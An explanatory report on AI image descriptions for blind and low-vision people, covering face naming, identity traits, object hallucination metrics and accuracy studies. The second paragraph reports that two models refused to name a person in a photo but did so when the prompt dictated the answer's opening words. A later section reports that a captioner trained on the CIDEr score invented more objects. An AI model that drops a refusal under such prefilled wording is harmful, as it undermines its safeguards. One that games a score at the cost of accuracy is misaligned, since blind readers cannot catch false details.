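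Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) said that Be My Eyes wanted basic descriptions of faces, without which blind people could not check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. The company was not asking for identification, which raises harder legal questions. OpenAI accepted this distinction in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). It trained the model to refuse to identify people, which the model did more than 98% of the time in tests that included celebrities, members of Congress and OpenAI's own employees. It also made the model refuse most requests to judge a person's race, gender or age. OpenAI was designing a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone. Blind people have since used the app to ask how they look.

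Companies still have different policies on naming people in images. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude cannot be used for this and refuses to do it. Amazon's *Image understanding limitations* has the same rule for its Nova models. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named Barack Obama from a photograph. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined, but both named him when a prompt dictated the opening words of the answer, so they were able to recognize him.

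If every model were allowed to name people, some of the names would be wrong. One of the 2025 models, Mistral Small 3.2, misidentified Priscilla Chan as Sheryl Sandberg in a photo with Mark Zuckerberg. A blind reader who hears "a woman walking beside a man" knows that information is missing, but a description with a wrong name gives no sign of the error.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, may be reconsidering whether to name people. In June 2026, *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) relayed a WIRED report that the app for Meta's smart glasses contained code for an unreleased feature called NameTag, apparently meant to identify people the wearer looks at. Meta removed the code a day after WIRED found it, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). The following month, Meta's chief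 technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the company was exploring several uses for face recognition, including as a tool for visually impaired people, according to *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026). The benefit to blind people is real, but it would also be a convenient justification for a feature that every other wearer could use to identify strangers.

### Race, gender and disability

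Descriptions leave out more than names. For the first version of Facebook's automatic alt text, 30 people reviewed 200,000 random photos and picked three to ten prominent concepts in each. The company took the 200 most frequent concepts and removed 103 of them, including gender words such as "woman" and "boy", vague adjectives such as "young" and "happy", and concepts that were too hard for the software to learn. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed these rules from Facebook's public statements and compared them with the alt text guidelines of two museums, Cooper Hewitt in New York and the Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago.

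Facebook required about 80% confidence to include most concepts in its alt text, but as much as 98% for a few sensitive ones. A representative indicated that race was one of these. The company made no public statement about disability, and it may not have needed a rule for it, because a list built from the 200 most common concepts would probably have excluded white canes and prosthetic legs.

The two museums recommend more description. Both use "person" by default. Cooper Hewitt allows writers to state gender if it is clearly performed or verifiable, while the Chicago museum requires it to be both evident and verifiable. Both prefer skin tone to racial labels unless the person's race is obvious and known. Cooper Hewitt also asks writers to describe visible physical disabilities and to give both the name and appearance of recognizable people, the combination that Larrimore and Verigan's raters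 scored highest.

Cooper Hewitt argues that equal access requires including these details, since blind visitors should be told what sighted visitors can see. Leaving them out can also destroy a picture's meaning. When the artist Lior Zalmanson ran famous photographs through Facebook's system, it described the one of President Kennedy in his car moments before the assassination as "Ten people, car".

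Hanley and colleagues separate three reasons for hesitating to describe traits such as gender, ethnicity or disability. The software may be inaccurate. A photograph may not be able to show the trait, since gender and ethnicity involve how people understand themselves and many disabilities are invisible. Or the trait may be visible and accurately identified but irrelevant to the image. More training data helps only with accuracy. A wheelchair, for instance, is easy to define and recognize, but mentioning it when describing a photo of a board meeting may draw attention to something unrelated to the meeting. If the photo accompanied a story about access to the building, the description would need to mention the wheelchair.

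A confidence threshold cannot settle whether a description should mention someone's race. A 98% confidence score for a racial label does not measure whether race matters in the picture or whether the person would use that word.

#### What the people described want

Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, interviewed 25 screen reader users, of whom 17 were Black, Indigenous or people of color and 11 were transgender or non-binary (three were both). They depend on image descriptions and are also more likely than most people to be described wrongly. The researchers recruited through activist groups, so the participants had probably thought more about the subject than a random sample would have.

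Most participants wanted more information about other people's appearance. Nineteen said this information was extremely important when a conversation concerned identity. One man, who is Black and deafblind, got into an argument online with an activist who accused him of talking like a typical man to a woman. He hadn't known she was a woman. Another participant learned only later that a colleague who complained about unequal pay was Black, and regretted missing the conversations they could have had. Others wanted to know whether the model in an advertisement for hair products had hair like theirs.

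Participants were less keen on having every description mention race, gender and disability. Several worried that this would emphasize appearance more than a sighted person would at a glance. Most left these details out when writing descriptions of themselves for friends, who already knew what they looked like. But seventeen regularly mentioned a white cane, guide dog or other access technology.

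When the writer can't ask the person in the photo, 24 of the 25 preferred concrete visual details to identity labels: skin tone instead of race, clothes and hairstyle instead of gender, a cane instead of "disabled". Bennett and colleagues illustrate this with a photo of someone in a mask walking down a street with a cane. If the writer knows how the person identifies, the description can begin "A Black, disabled, non-binary person". If not, it can begin "a person with darker skin", and for friends it might just be "Leila". The highest-rated description of the woman in the kitchen called her African American. By this standard, it should have mentioned her skin tone instead, unless the novice who wrote it knew how she identified.

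Appearance words have drawbacks too. One participant asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who has never perceived color. Two thought that a sighted writer who has made an assumption about someone's identity should state it instead of hiding it. Hanley and colleagues add that whoever chooses the details still influences what the reader concludes. A reader given only "person, red nail polish" is left to infer gender from the nail polish, while sighted people draw on dozens of subtler cues that no short description can include.

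The participants divided over whether software should describe appearance at all.

- Six wanted companies to release such descriptions and improve them over time. One of the 25 said he preferred something to nothing, even if some identities came out wrong.
- Nine opposed releasing them yet but hoped for a better version later. One of their worries was that biased descriptions would spread prejudice among blind people who had no other source of information about a picture.
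- Ten doubted that it was appropriate, given how companies had used personal data and how poorly fixed categories fit people.

Participants who had been mislabelled had particular reason for doubt. Microsoft's Seeing AI app had described one participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, as a 35-year-old woman in one picture and a 50-year-old man in another. The participant found this both funny and frustrating. Nine of the 11 transgender and non-binary participants said that being misrepresented, by people or software, had seriously affected them.

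The interviews took place before multimodal models became common. These models can follow the advice about appearance words, because a prompt can ask for skin tone, clothing and equipment and forbid guesses about identity. But prompting a model to pay attention to disability, so that it isn't left out, can lead the model to invent details. In an example from *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model received a photo of a woman in military uniform standing in front of an airplane, with a prompt that mentioned disability. The model described her posture and steady gaze as ways of coping with poor eyesight, although nothing in the photo suggested that her eyesight was poor.

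Twenty-four of Bennett's participants said that people in photos should control how software describes them, including whether it analyzes them at all. Some suggested that platforms could take pronouns from a user's profile. Hanley and colleagues consider a similar idea, in which face recognition finds the person and the software repeats only what that person has chosen to share. They worry that this would pressure people to accept face recognition to avoid being described badly. Facebook has since deleted the face recognition templates this approach would need, but when a poster tags a friend, the tag identifies the person. The platform could use it to fill in the friend's name and chosen pronouns without analyzing anyone's face.

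## Misidentified animals and objects that are not there

Misidentifications and hallucinations give the listener false information, not just an incomplete description, as when someone is left out. A screen reader speaks the false parts exactly as it speaks the true ones.

Misidentified animals and invented objects need different corrections. If software calls the lost whippet a deer, changing "deer" to "animal" makes the description true. If it describes a ball in the dog's mouth when there is none, the only fix is to delete the mention of the ball.

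It can be hard to tell whether software has misidentified an object or hallucinated one. Software that labels a sheep in a kitchen as a cat has misidentified the sheep. If it reports sheep in an empty field, it has hallucinated them, unless a pale boulder triggered the label, in which case it has misidentified the boulder. A concept tagger outputs only words, which don't show which error occurred. An object detector also marks where it found each thing, so a box around the boulder would show that the software had mistaken it for a sheep.

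HeyDingus' *Alt Text is (Actually) Enabled on Threads* describes a photo of the blogger eating on the floor of his new house beside his dog. In 2023, Threads automatically described it as "Maybe an image of one person, golden retriever, and pet food." The photo did contain food, but Threads misidentified it as pet food, probably because the dog was next to the plate.

### Sheep in the wrong places

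In March 2018 Janelle Shane, who writes about machine learning mistakes, tested Microsoft Azure's image-recognition service, from the line of models that Word and PowerPoint used for alt text, and published the results on her blog, AI Weirdness (2018). The service reported sheep in photos of green, treeless hills where there were none. Shane zoomed in on one photo and checked every speck. The same error occurred with every landscape of that type, and the service also tagged one rainy scene "rainbow".

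Real sheep and goats in unusual places had the opposite problem.

| In the photo | What the software reported |
|---|---|
| Sheep indoors | Cats |
| A sheep or goat in someone's arms | Dogs |
| Sheep on leashes | Dogs |
| Sheep in cars | Dogs or cats |
| Sheep painted orange | Flowers |
| Sheep in water | Birds, even polar bears |
| Goats in trees | Birds, possibly giraffes |

The orange sheep show that an unusual color can cause misidentification, just as an unusual place can. Shane mentions a rumor that the original training photos contained too many giraffes.

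Shane's examples are anecdotes, and she gives no error rate. She also collected examples in a Twitter thread, mostly using another program, NeuralTalk2, so some of the wrong names in the table may not have come from Microsoft's. She does attribute the sheep in the empty fields to Azure.

### How the setting decides the name

Most photos labelled "sheep" show both the animal and a grassy hillside, and the labels don't specify which one the word refers to. During training, both grass and wool therefore come to raise an image model's score for "sheep".

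The setting of a photo usually helps identify what is in it, but it can also mislead, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a pale woolly shape fits a sheep ten times better than it fits a cat. If the training photos of hillsides showed 50 sheep for every cat, the odds for that shape on a hillside are 10 × 50, or 500 to 1, in favor of a sheep. If the training photos of kitchens showed 100 cats for every sheep, the odds for the same shape in a kitchen are 10 to 1 in favor of a cat, because the setting outweighs the shape.

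The same arithmetic can make software report sheep in an empty field. Distant sheep are only a few pale pixels, so not seeing any is weak evidence that there are none. Suppose 80% of the training photos of similar fields were labelled "sheep", which makes the odds 4 to 1. Suppose also that photos with no discernible sheep are three times as common among the unlabelled photos as among the labelled ones. The odds that a new photo with no discernible sheep would be labelled "sheep" are then 4 to 3, or 57%, and software that reports anything above 50% will report sheep.

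#### Measuring the effect

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how strongly two kinds of object go together with a quantity named normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ (−log p(x, y))

Here p(x) is the share of photos that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. NPMI is 1 for things that always appear together, 0 for things that appear together as often as chance predicts, and −1 for things that never appear together. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photos show a toaster, 200 show a microwave and 50 show both. Only 2 photos would be expected to show both by chance, and the NPMI is 3.22 / 5.30, or about 0.61.

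The researchers calculated these values from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photos, and compared how well models recognized the same kinds of object in usual and unusual combinations. All five families of model did worse on the unusual combinations, by 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points. More training data did not close the gap. It was 9.5 points for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text and was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and 11.0 points for OpenCLIP, a similar model trained on 2 billion. Larger models narrowed the gap but did not remove it.

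Unusual surroundings barely affect people's ability to recognize objects. Gairola and colleagues generated realistic scenes in which an object stood either alone or beside things that never accompany it in COCO, such as a giraffe beside a toaster. Human viewers named the main object in 98.3% of the scenes where it stood alone and 97.3% of those with unusual pairings. A recognition model's score fell from 98% to 67%. Training the model on images with objects pasted into unusual pairings raised its score on the unusual scenes to 97%, but on real photos it only reduced the gap from 5.5 points to 3.9. The researchers did not try this training on multimodal models, which learn their associations from web-scale training. The one multimodal model they tested on the generated scenes, LLaVA-OneVision, had smaller gaps than the older kinds of model.

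Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of photos and pasted them onto backgrounds that fitted them less and less well. Accuracy fell steadily in all 35 models they tested, by 9 to 19 points between the best-fitting backgrounds and the worst. When they erased the objects and showed six representative models only what was left, the models still named the erased object 13.3% of the time, choosing from 1,000 possible names. Natural scenes misled the models most, while some indoor and urban backgrounds had the reverse effect. In one model, many patches of the image individually matched the right object, but some errors arose when the network combined the patches into one answer. A better way of combining them recovered up to 5.7 points of accuracy.

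Multimodal models can also report objects that are not in the image. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.6-7B, a small open model. The model reported an object in 61.2% of images that showed only the object's usual background, and in 64.8% of images from which the researchers had painted the object out. Further training aimed at the associations between objects and their backgrounds cut the false reports to between 12% and 23%. The researchers built the test scenes to provoke the error, so these figures do not show how often it occurs in ordinary photos.

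### Counting invented objects

Researchers used to score machine-written captions by how closely their wording matched captions that people had written. A fluent caption could do well on such a score with an invented object in it. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, therefore proposed CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two forms, one per object mentioned ("instance") and one per sentence:

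- CHAIRi = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = sentences with an invented object ÷ all sentences

CHAIR covers only the 80 kinds of object that COCO's annotators outlined, such as dogs, benches and frisbees. A program matches the words in a caption to these kinds, so "woman" and "player" both count as "person". It then checks them against the outlined objects and the captions that people wrote for the same photo. It needs both because annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and caption writers leave out much of what a photo shows.

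Take three descriptions of three photos. The second is a real machine caption from Rohrbach and colleagues' work.

| Description | Objects mentioned | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| A dog stands on a beach with a frisbee. | dog, frisbee | frisbee |
| A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. | person, cell phone, bench | bench |
| A cat sleeps on a bed. | cat, bed | none |

"Beach" does not count because it is not one of the 80 kinds of object. The descriptions mention seven objects, two of them invented, so CHAIRi is 2/7, or about 0.29. Two of the three sentences contain an invented object, so CHAIRs is 2/3, or about 0.67.

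If the second sentence no longer mentions the bench and the first reads "A dog stands on a chair with a frisbee", with the chair invented too, CHAIRi is still 2/7 but CHAIRs falls to 1/3. CHAIRi is the share of objects named to the listener that are not in the image, and CHAIRs is the share of sentences that name at least one such object.

Researchers still use CHAIR, but not always in the same way. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses detailed descriptions from models and reports the share of whole captions, rather than of sentences, that contain an invented object. Longer captions are more likely to contain one. If each sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing an invented object, 41% of five-sentence captions would contain at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). A CHAIRs figure from 2026 can therefore be far worse than one from 2018 even if the newer model is more accurate per sentence.

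CHAIR does not distinguish misidentified objects from invented ones. If a caption says "a cat in a kitchen" and the photo shows a sheep there, the cat counts as a hallucination. The metric does not cover errors in color, position or lighting. It also does not penalize omissions, so a model can improve its score by mentioning fewer things.

#### Inventions that come from the words

Rohrbach and colleagues found in 2018 that between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions they tested mentioned an object that was not in the photo. Furniture made up 20% to 50% of these objects, and dining tables were the most common, often after words like "sitting" or "on top of". Captions tended to add a laptop to photos of cats and a chair to photos of dogs.

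Some of these errors came from the part of the software that handles language. One program described a photo as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although there was no fork. To trace the error, the researchers trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the word model's top prediction was "fork". In general, the programs that invented the most objects made mistakes like those of the word model. The invented objects also appeared late in the descriptions, at the sixth word on average in sentences of nine words.

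Training captioning programs to raise their scores on the usual measures could make them invent more objects. When developers trained one program directly to raise its score on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, the share of its captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. CIDEr scores went up when captions sounded right and dropped too little when they included invented objects.

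### People labelled as animals

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". The label repeated an old racist insult, and Google apologized. In *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), The New York Times reports two former employees' explanation that Google had trained the system on too few photos of Black people and asked too few employees to test the app before release. On this account, the error occurred because the system had not learned to recognize darker-skinned people reliably, not because of the setting of the photos.

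Facebook made a similar error in September 2021, when people who watched a newspaper's video featuring Black men saw the prompt "Keep seeing videos about Primates?" NPR's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) reports that the video had been online for more than a year. Facebook apologized, switched off the feature that recommended topics and said it was investigating the cause. According to The New York Times, Google's Nest home-security camera also mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, and the company fixed the problem before release.

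These labels were not alt text, but concept taggers get their words from the same kind of classifier. If "gorilla" had been used as alt text, a screen reader would have read it out as the description of a friend, and a blind user, unlike Alciné, could not have seen that it was wrong.

#### Blocking the label

Google's remedy was to block the word "gorilla" in Google Photos. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested the service with 40,000 images that included many animals. Google Photos found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and a spokesperson confirmed that Google had blocked all four. Searches for baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans still worked.

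The New York Times repeated the test in 2023 with 44 images. Google Photos found lemurs but no other primates, so its block had apparently grown to include baboons and orangutans. Apple Photos behaved the same way, except that it returned a picture of Gorilla Tape because the word "gorilla" was on the roll. Microsoft OneDrive found no animals. Amazon Photos returned gorillas mixed in with other primates.

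Google's software could probably recognize gorillas by then. When the reporters showed one to Google Lens, an image-search tool, it did not name the animal but returned photos of other gorillas as visual matches. Google said that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

The argument for the block rests on scale. Software that mistook a person for an ape only once in 10 million photos would still do so 100 times in a billion. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while", since few people need to label a gorilla and one mistake can do serious social damage. But the block also hides whether Google has fixed the underlying fault. Alciné said that he would never trust such software again. The block also harms blind users more than sighted users, who lose only a convenience. A blind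 visitor to a zoo's web page who relies on such a system gets "outdoor, grass" for a photo of a gorilla.

Whether the block still holds is unclear. The press does not appear to have published a test since the one in 2023. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated exhibit page, states that the block remains in place "nearly a decade later", but it lists the 2023 article among its sources. Google has since added a search based on its Gemini models. Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reports that users will be able to switch back to the classic version, so whether the block applies may now depend on which version a person uses.

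A company can easily block a word when its software picks labels from a list. A multimodal model can write any word, so the company would have to train the model to avoid the word or filter the finished text.

### What multimodal models still get wrong

The DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing, tested three multimodal services on pictures from an open science textbook. DAISY Consortium's *AI Generated Image Description Myths Tested* covers Gemini Flash, a version of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, and gives each image to the services without the text around it. All three wrote very good descriptions overall, and all three made mistakes:

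- One description placed a plant in a garden that the picture did not show.
- Another put the light source on the right when it was on the left.
- A third described the wall in the background as wooden boxes.

The garden is a hallucination that follows from the setting, since plants usually grow in gardens. The wooden boxes are a misidentification. CHAIR would have missed all three errors because its 80 kinds of object do not include gardens, walls or light.

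DAISY also had Gemini 2.0 Flash describe one photo of a toad with three different prompts. The prompt "write alt text" produced a description with light coming from the left, but a prompt to describe the image for a blind person produced one with light coming from the right, so one of them appears to be wrong. The third prompt, which gave an example of the style wanted, produced "A green toad sits on a concrete surface", which does not mention the light. Shorter descriptions leave less room for such errors, and few readers of a biology textbook need to know where the light comes from.

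DAISY gives no error rates, and the services now have newer versions. But models are known to have trouble telling left from right. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 openly available models which side of a bird a marked body part was on. Even when they had named the part correctly, 17 of the models identified the side no better than chance.

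#### Naming the species

DAISY found that Gemini was excellent at recognizing species, while GPT-4o rarely named one unless it was obvious or requested in the prompt. In larger tests, accuracy falls quickly as the name becomes more specific. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, gave the model InternVL3 multiple-choice questions about birds. It was right 99.8% of the time when choosing between broad categories such as birds and insects, 90.8% when choosing between groups such as albatrosses and gulls, and 61.2% when choosing between closely related species, such as two kinds of albatross.

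Naming an organism in alt text is harder than answering a multiple-choice question, because the model has no options to choose from. The 18 models in Rayeed and colleagues' study gave an organism's common name correctly 3.9% of the time when they had to produce it themselves, and 64.5% of the time when they chose among four names, where guessing would have scored 25%. The open question required an exact match, which may have marked some reasonable answers wrong, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

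Leading commercial models have also struggled to identify birds. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on clear photos from a set covering 3,442 bird species. GPT-5 named the right species 10.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.7%. They got the genus, the next level up, right 45.6% and 52.8% of the time, respectively. Both models date from 2025 and have stronger successors. The set also includes many birds that few people could name, which makes it a much harder test than a photo of a robin on a lawn.

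Dog breeds are easier too. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL picked the right breed from a short list 96.7% of the time. A recent model has a fair chance of recognizing the missing dog as a whippet, especially if the prompt asks for the breed.

Small models that run on a user's own device do worse than large ones and sometimes make names up. Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026), in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, tested four small models on 96 species. When choosing from the full list, the models were right on 31% to 57% of clear wildlife photos and 18% to 34% of photos from automatic cameras in the field, where animals are often blurred, dark or half out of the frame. Without a list, 5.9% to 9.6% of their answers were correctly formed Latin names for species that do not exist. Cropping a photo tightly around the animal lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps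 because it removed the surroundings. Surroundings can lead software to label a sheep in a kitchen as a cat, but they also help it name an animal photographed where it normally lives.

A better description would be only as specific as the photo allows. Lawrence and colleagues tested whether models do this, using about 3,250 photos in which experienced birdwatchers could not identify the species because the view was blocked, the image was poor or only the bird's call would distinguish it. The models were barely better than chance at telling these photos from the answerable ones. They declined to answer between 3% and 23% of the time, depending on how the researchers worded the same instruction. Yet GPT-5 gave the right genus for 58.6% of the unanswerable photos and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 60.1%, so "a small flycatcher" would often have been true where a species name was a guess.

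## How often descriptions are wrong now, and for which pictures

GPT-5 recognized few of the rare birds researchers showed it, but it might do well with a wedding photo or a sales chart. An error rate depends on the model, the pictures and what the researchers count as an error. They might count a missing brand name or a false number, or only objects that are not in the picture.

### Four services in 2020

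In late 2020, Leotta, Mori and Ribaudo compared four services for *Evaluating the effectiveness of automatic image captioning for web accessibility* (2022): Microsoft's Azure Computer Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Cloudsight and the Chrome extension Auto Alt-Text. Amazon's service returned tags, and the others wrote phrases. The researchers took 60 images from Wikipedia articles about famous people, landmarks and everyday subjects, and asked 76 computer science students to rate the machine descriptions and the alt text written by Wikipedia's contributors, without telling them which was which. A score of 1 meant totally wrong, 2 wrong with some things right, 3 vague, 4 correct and 5 precise.

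| Pictures | Wikipedia's text | Azure | Amazon | Cloudsight | Auto Alt-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.43 | 3.74 | 3.69 | 2.95 | 2.29 |
| Landmarks | 4.44 | 2.72 | 3.36 | 3.50 | 1.93 |
| Everyday subjects | 4.07 | 2.69 | 3.46 | 3.17 | 2.46 |
| All | 4.31 | 3.05 | 3.50 | 3.20 | 2.23 |

Descriptions by Wikipedia's contributors ranked first in every category and were often only a few words long, such as "John Lennon 1969". Among the services, Azure ranked first for people and third for landmarks, and Cloudsight the reverse. Azure probably did best on people because it could name celebrities. It produced "John Lennon in glasses looking at the camera", where Cloudsight produced "man in black framed eyeglasses". Microsoft now blurs faces before Word and PowerPoint describe a picture, so those programs no longer have this advantage.

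About 65% of the students' ratings for Auto Alt-Text marked its descriptions as wrong, and about 55% of their ratings for Amazon marked its tags as correct or precise. These are not pure error rates, because students could rate a true description as wrong. For example, Azure accurately described the Manhattan skyline as "a large body of water with a city in the background", but 13 of 38 students rated this as wrong, presumably because the water was not the subject.

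Azure described a picture of four small heaps of sugar as "a close up of a teddy bear" with a confidence of 0.71. A product that discarded descriptions with a confidence below 0.7 would still have published this one.

The software in Larrimore and Verigan's 2023 test averaged only 1.9 out of 5. That test used different tools, different raters and five different pictures, so the two averages do not show that software got worse between the tests.

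### Nine models on photos and film scenes

To measure progress, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, gave the same pictures to nine models from 2017 to 2025. Four were older captioning models, and five were multimodal models: OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT4-o1 and GPT-5.1, and two generations of Google's Gemini.

Half of the 200 pictures were random photos from COCO, the collection of everyday scenes that the CHAIR measure also uses. The other half were film frames. Ten research assistants chose frames that raise questions about how people are behaving toward each other, because a model can caption a kitchen well without understanding social behavior.

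Twenty online workers described each picture, and 50 others voted for the best descriptions. The description with the most votes became the reference. The researchers called the next four "top-ranked" and the last four "bottom-ranked" to compare the models with a range of human performance.

They then scored each model's description by its similarity to the reference. Software turns a sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists a and b:

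similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. These scores agreed with human raters better than the raters agreed with each other, but the researchers checked this only for three of the older models.

#### Five kinds of error

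| Error | What goes wrong | Example | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.71 |
| Detection | The model does not find something that matters | A flashlight | 0.41 |
| Recognition | The model finds it and gives it the wrong name | A doorway called a mirror | 0.41 |
| Hallucination | The description mentions something that is not there | A frisbee | 0.38 |
| Scene understanding | The model recognizes something that matters but leaves it out | A hospital ward | 0.47 |
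| Spatial dependence | The model relies on different parts of the picture than people do | | 0.56 |

Even descriptions without errors averaged only 0.71, since two people can describe a scene correctly in different words.

Detection errors and scene understanding errors both leave something out of the description the listener hears. To tell them apart in the older models, Murlidaran and Eckstein looked at the boxes drawn by the models' object detectors. If there was no box around a flashlight, for example, the model had not detected it. The newer models do not expose such boxes, so the researchers asked them questions, such as whether a person standing next to a wall had an object in their hands. They recorded a detection error if the model could not find the object, and a scene understanding error if it found and named it.

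The difference matters to a blind reader who can ask questions. Gemini recognized the hospital ward but did not mention it, so a reader who asked where the scene took place would probably have been told. Asking would not help with the flashlight, because the model could not detect it. However, asking whether someone is holding an object hints that they are, so the method may have counted some detection errors as scene understanding errors.

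To find spatial dependence errors, the researchers covered a third of the picture at a time and checked whether the model's description changed for the same thirds as people's descriptions did. This is the least reliable of the five measures because each comparison uses only three numbers, one for each third.

#### What changed between 2017 and 2025

The older models were about as good as the bottom-ranked human descriptions on the COCO photos but clearly worse on the film scenes. The multimodal models came close to the top-ranked human descriptions on both sets and almost eliminated every type of error except spatial dependence.

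In one scene, a boy laughs and yelps while a nurse gives him a vaccination. The 2017 model produced "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." GPT4-o1 described a young patient getting an injection from a medical professional and "reacting energetically" to it.

The multimodal models might have seen the films, or writing about them, in training, so Murlidaran and Eckstein repeated the test on 100 similar pictures that had never been online. The newer models again came close to human performance.

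The similarity scores in the table are averages over all nine models. Most of the errors came from the older models, whose descriptions were also worse in other ways, so the drop from 0.71 to about 0.4 probably overstates how much a single mistake lowers a good description's score.

The test can also miss errors. It covers 200 pictures and one-sentence descriptions, and the prompt told the multimodal models to leave out objects that do not help explain the scene. A short sentence about the main event is less likely to include the mistakes about light, walls and left and right that appeared in DAISY's longer descriptions. The error types mostly concern objects, so they can miss a wrong action. In one COCO photo, a wave throws a man off his surfboard and he falls backward. GPT4-o1 described him as "maneuvering his board on a breaking wave". The objects are correct, but a listener would think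 he was still riding the wave.

### Photos taken by blind and low-vision people

COCO photos and film frames are mostly sharp and well composed. Blind and low-vision people also photograph things to find out what they are, and they can't check the picture before sending it. *CANVAS*, a 2026 study of descriptions of art, notes that models trained on conventional photo collections did poorly on such pictures.

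Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who use AI tools to describe images. More than two-thirds mostly or always relied on AI alone to read a food label. Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part of the process, and most needed two or three attempts. They thought bad framing and blur harmed descriptions most. The error they encountered most often was an accurate description that lacked the detail they needed, such as "beans" with no mention of the kind, and the one they encountered least often was a completely invented description.

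The researchers then tested four models on 1,859 photos of household products that blind people had taken. They used only photos that most of the sighted workers who saw them could describe. Of these, 729 had no visible flaw. The other 1,130 were blurred, rotated, badly lit or obstructed, or cut off part of the product (misframing). A description had to give the right product, brand and variety, so "chicken soup" counted as wrong for a particular company's chicken corn chowder. Four researchers judged all 7,436 descriptions by hand.

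| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotated only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Misframed only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blurred only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Blurred, misframed and rotated | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| All flawed photos | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

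GPT-4.1 was wrong on 1.5% of the clear photos and 25.1% of the flawed ones, about 17 times as often. Garg and colleagues also report how much the flaws lowered the odds of a right answer. GPT-4.1 got 718 clear photos right and 11 wrong, odds of about 65 to 1. On photos whose only flaw was blur, it got 112 right and 31 wrong, odds of about 3.6 to 1, or roughly 94% lower.

Blur reduced accuracy most for GPT-4.1 and Llama, and misframing did so for Gemini. Molmo did worst with rotation, which barely affects people because they can tilt their heads. Llama and Molmo are openly available, so people can run them on their own hardware and keep their photos private, as some respondents wanted, but for now these models are much less accurate than GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

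Many of the wrong answers were plausible. One photo of a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero showed the word "zero" but not the brand, and three models called it Pepsi while GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper. Gemini called a blurred can of light red kidney beans sliced strawberries, and Llama called it tomato soup. The prompt told the models to avoid vague language, which may have encouraged such guesses. All four models failed to identify a blurred, sideways box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, when half of the "M" was out of the frame. Three of the four got it right in a second photo that showed the whole letter.

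Some answers may also be right for the wrong reason. In *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026) asked open models questions about photos taken by visually impaired people and traced which part of the picture each answer depended on. The models often answered correctly while relying on the wrong region, although the researchers warn that their tracing software was imprecise.

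#### Why the results do not conflict

Murlidaran and Eckstein found that the newest models they tested had almost stopped making mistakes, and Garg and colleagues found one mistake in every four flawed photos. But on clear photos GPT-4.1 was almost always right in Garg's test too. The overall error rate therefore depends on the mix of photos:

error rate = (share of clear photos × 1.5%) + (share of flawed photos × 25.1%)

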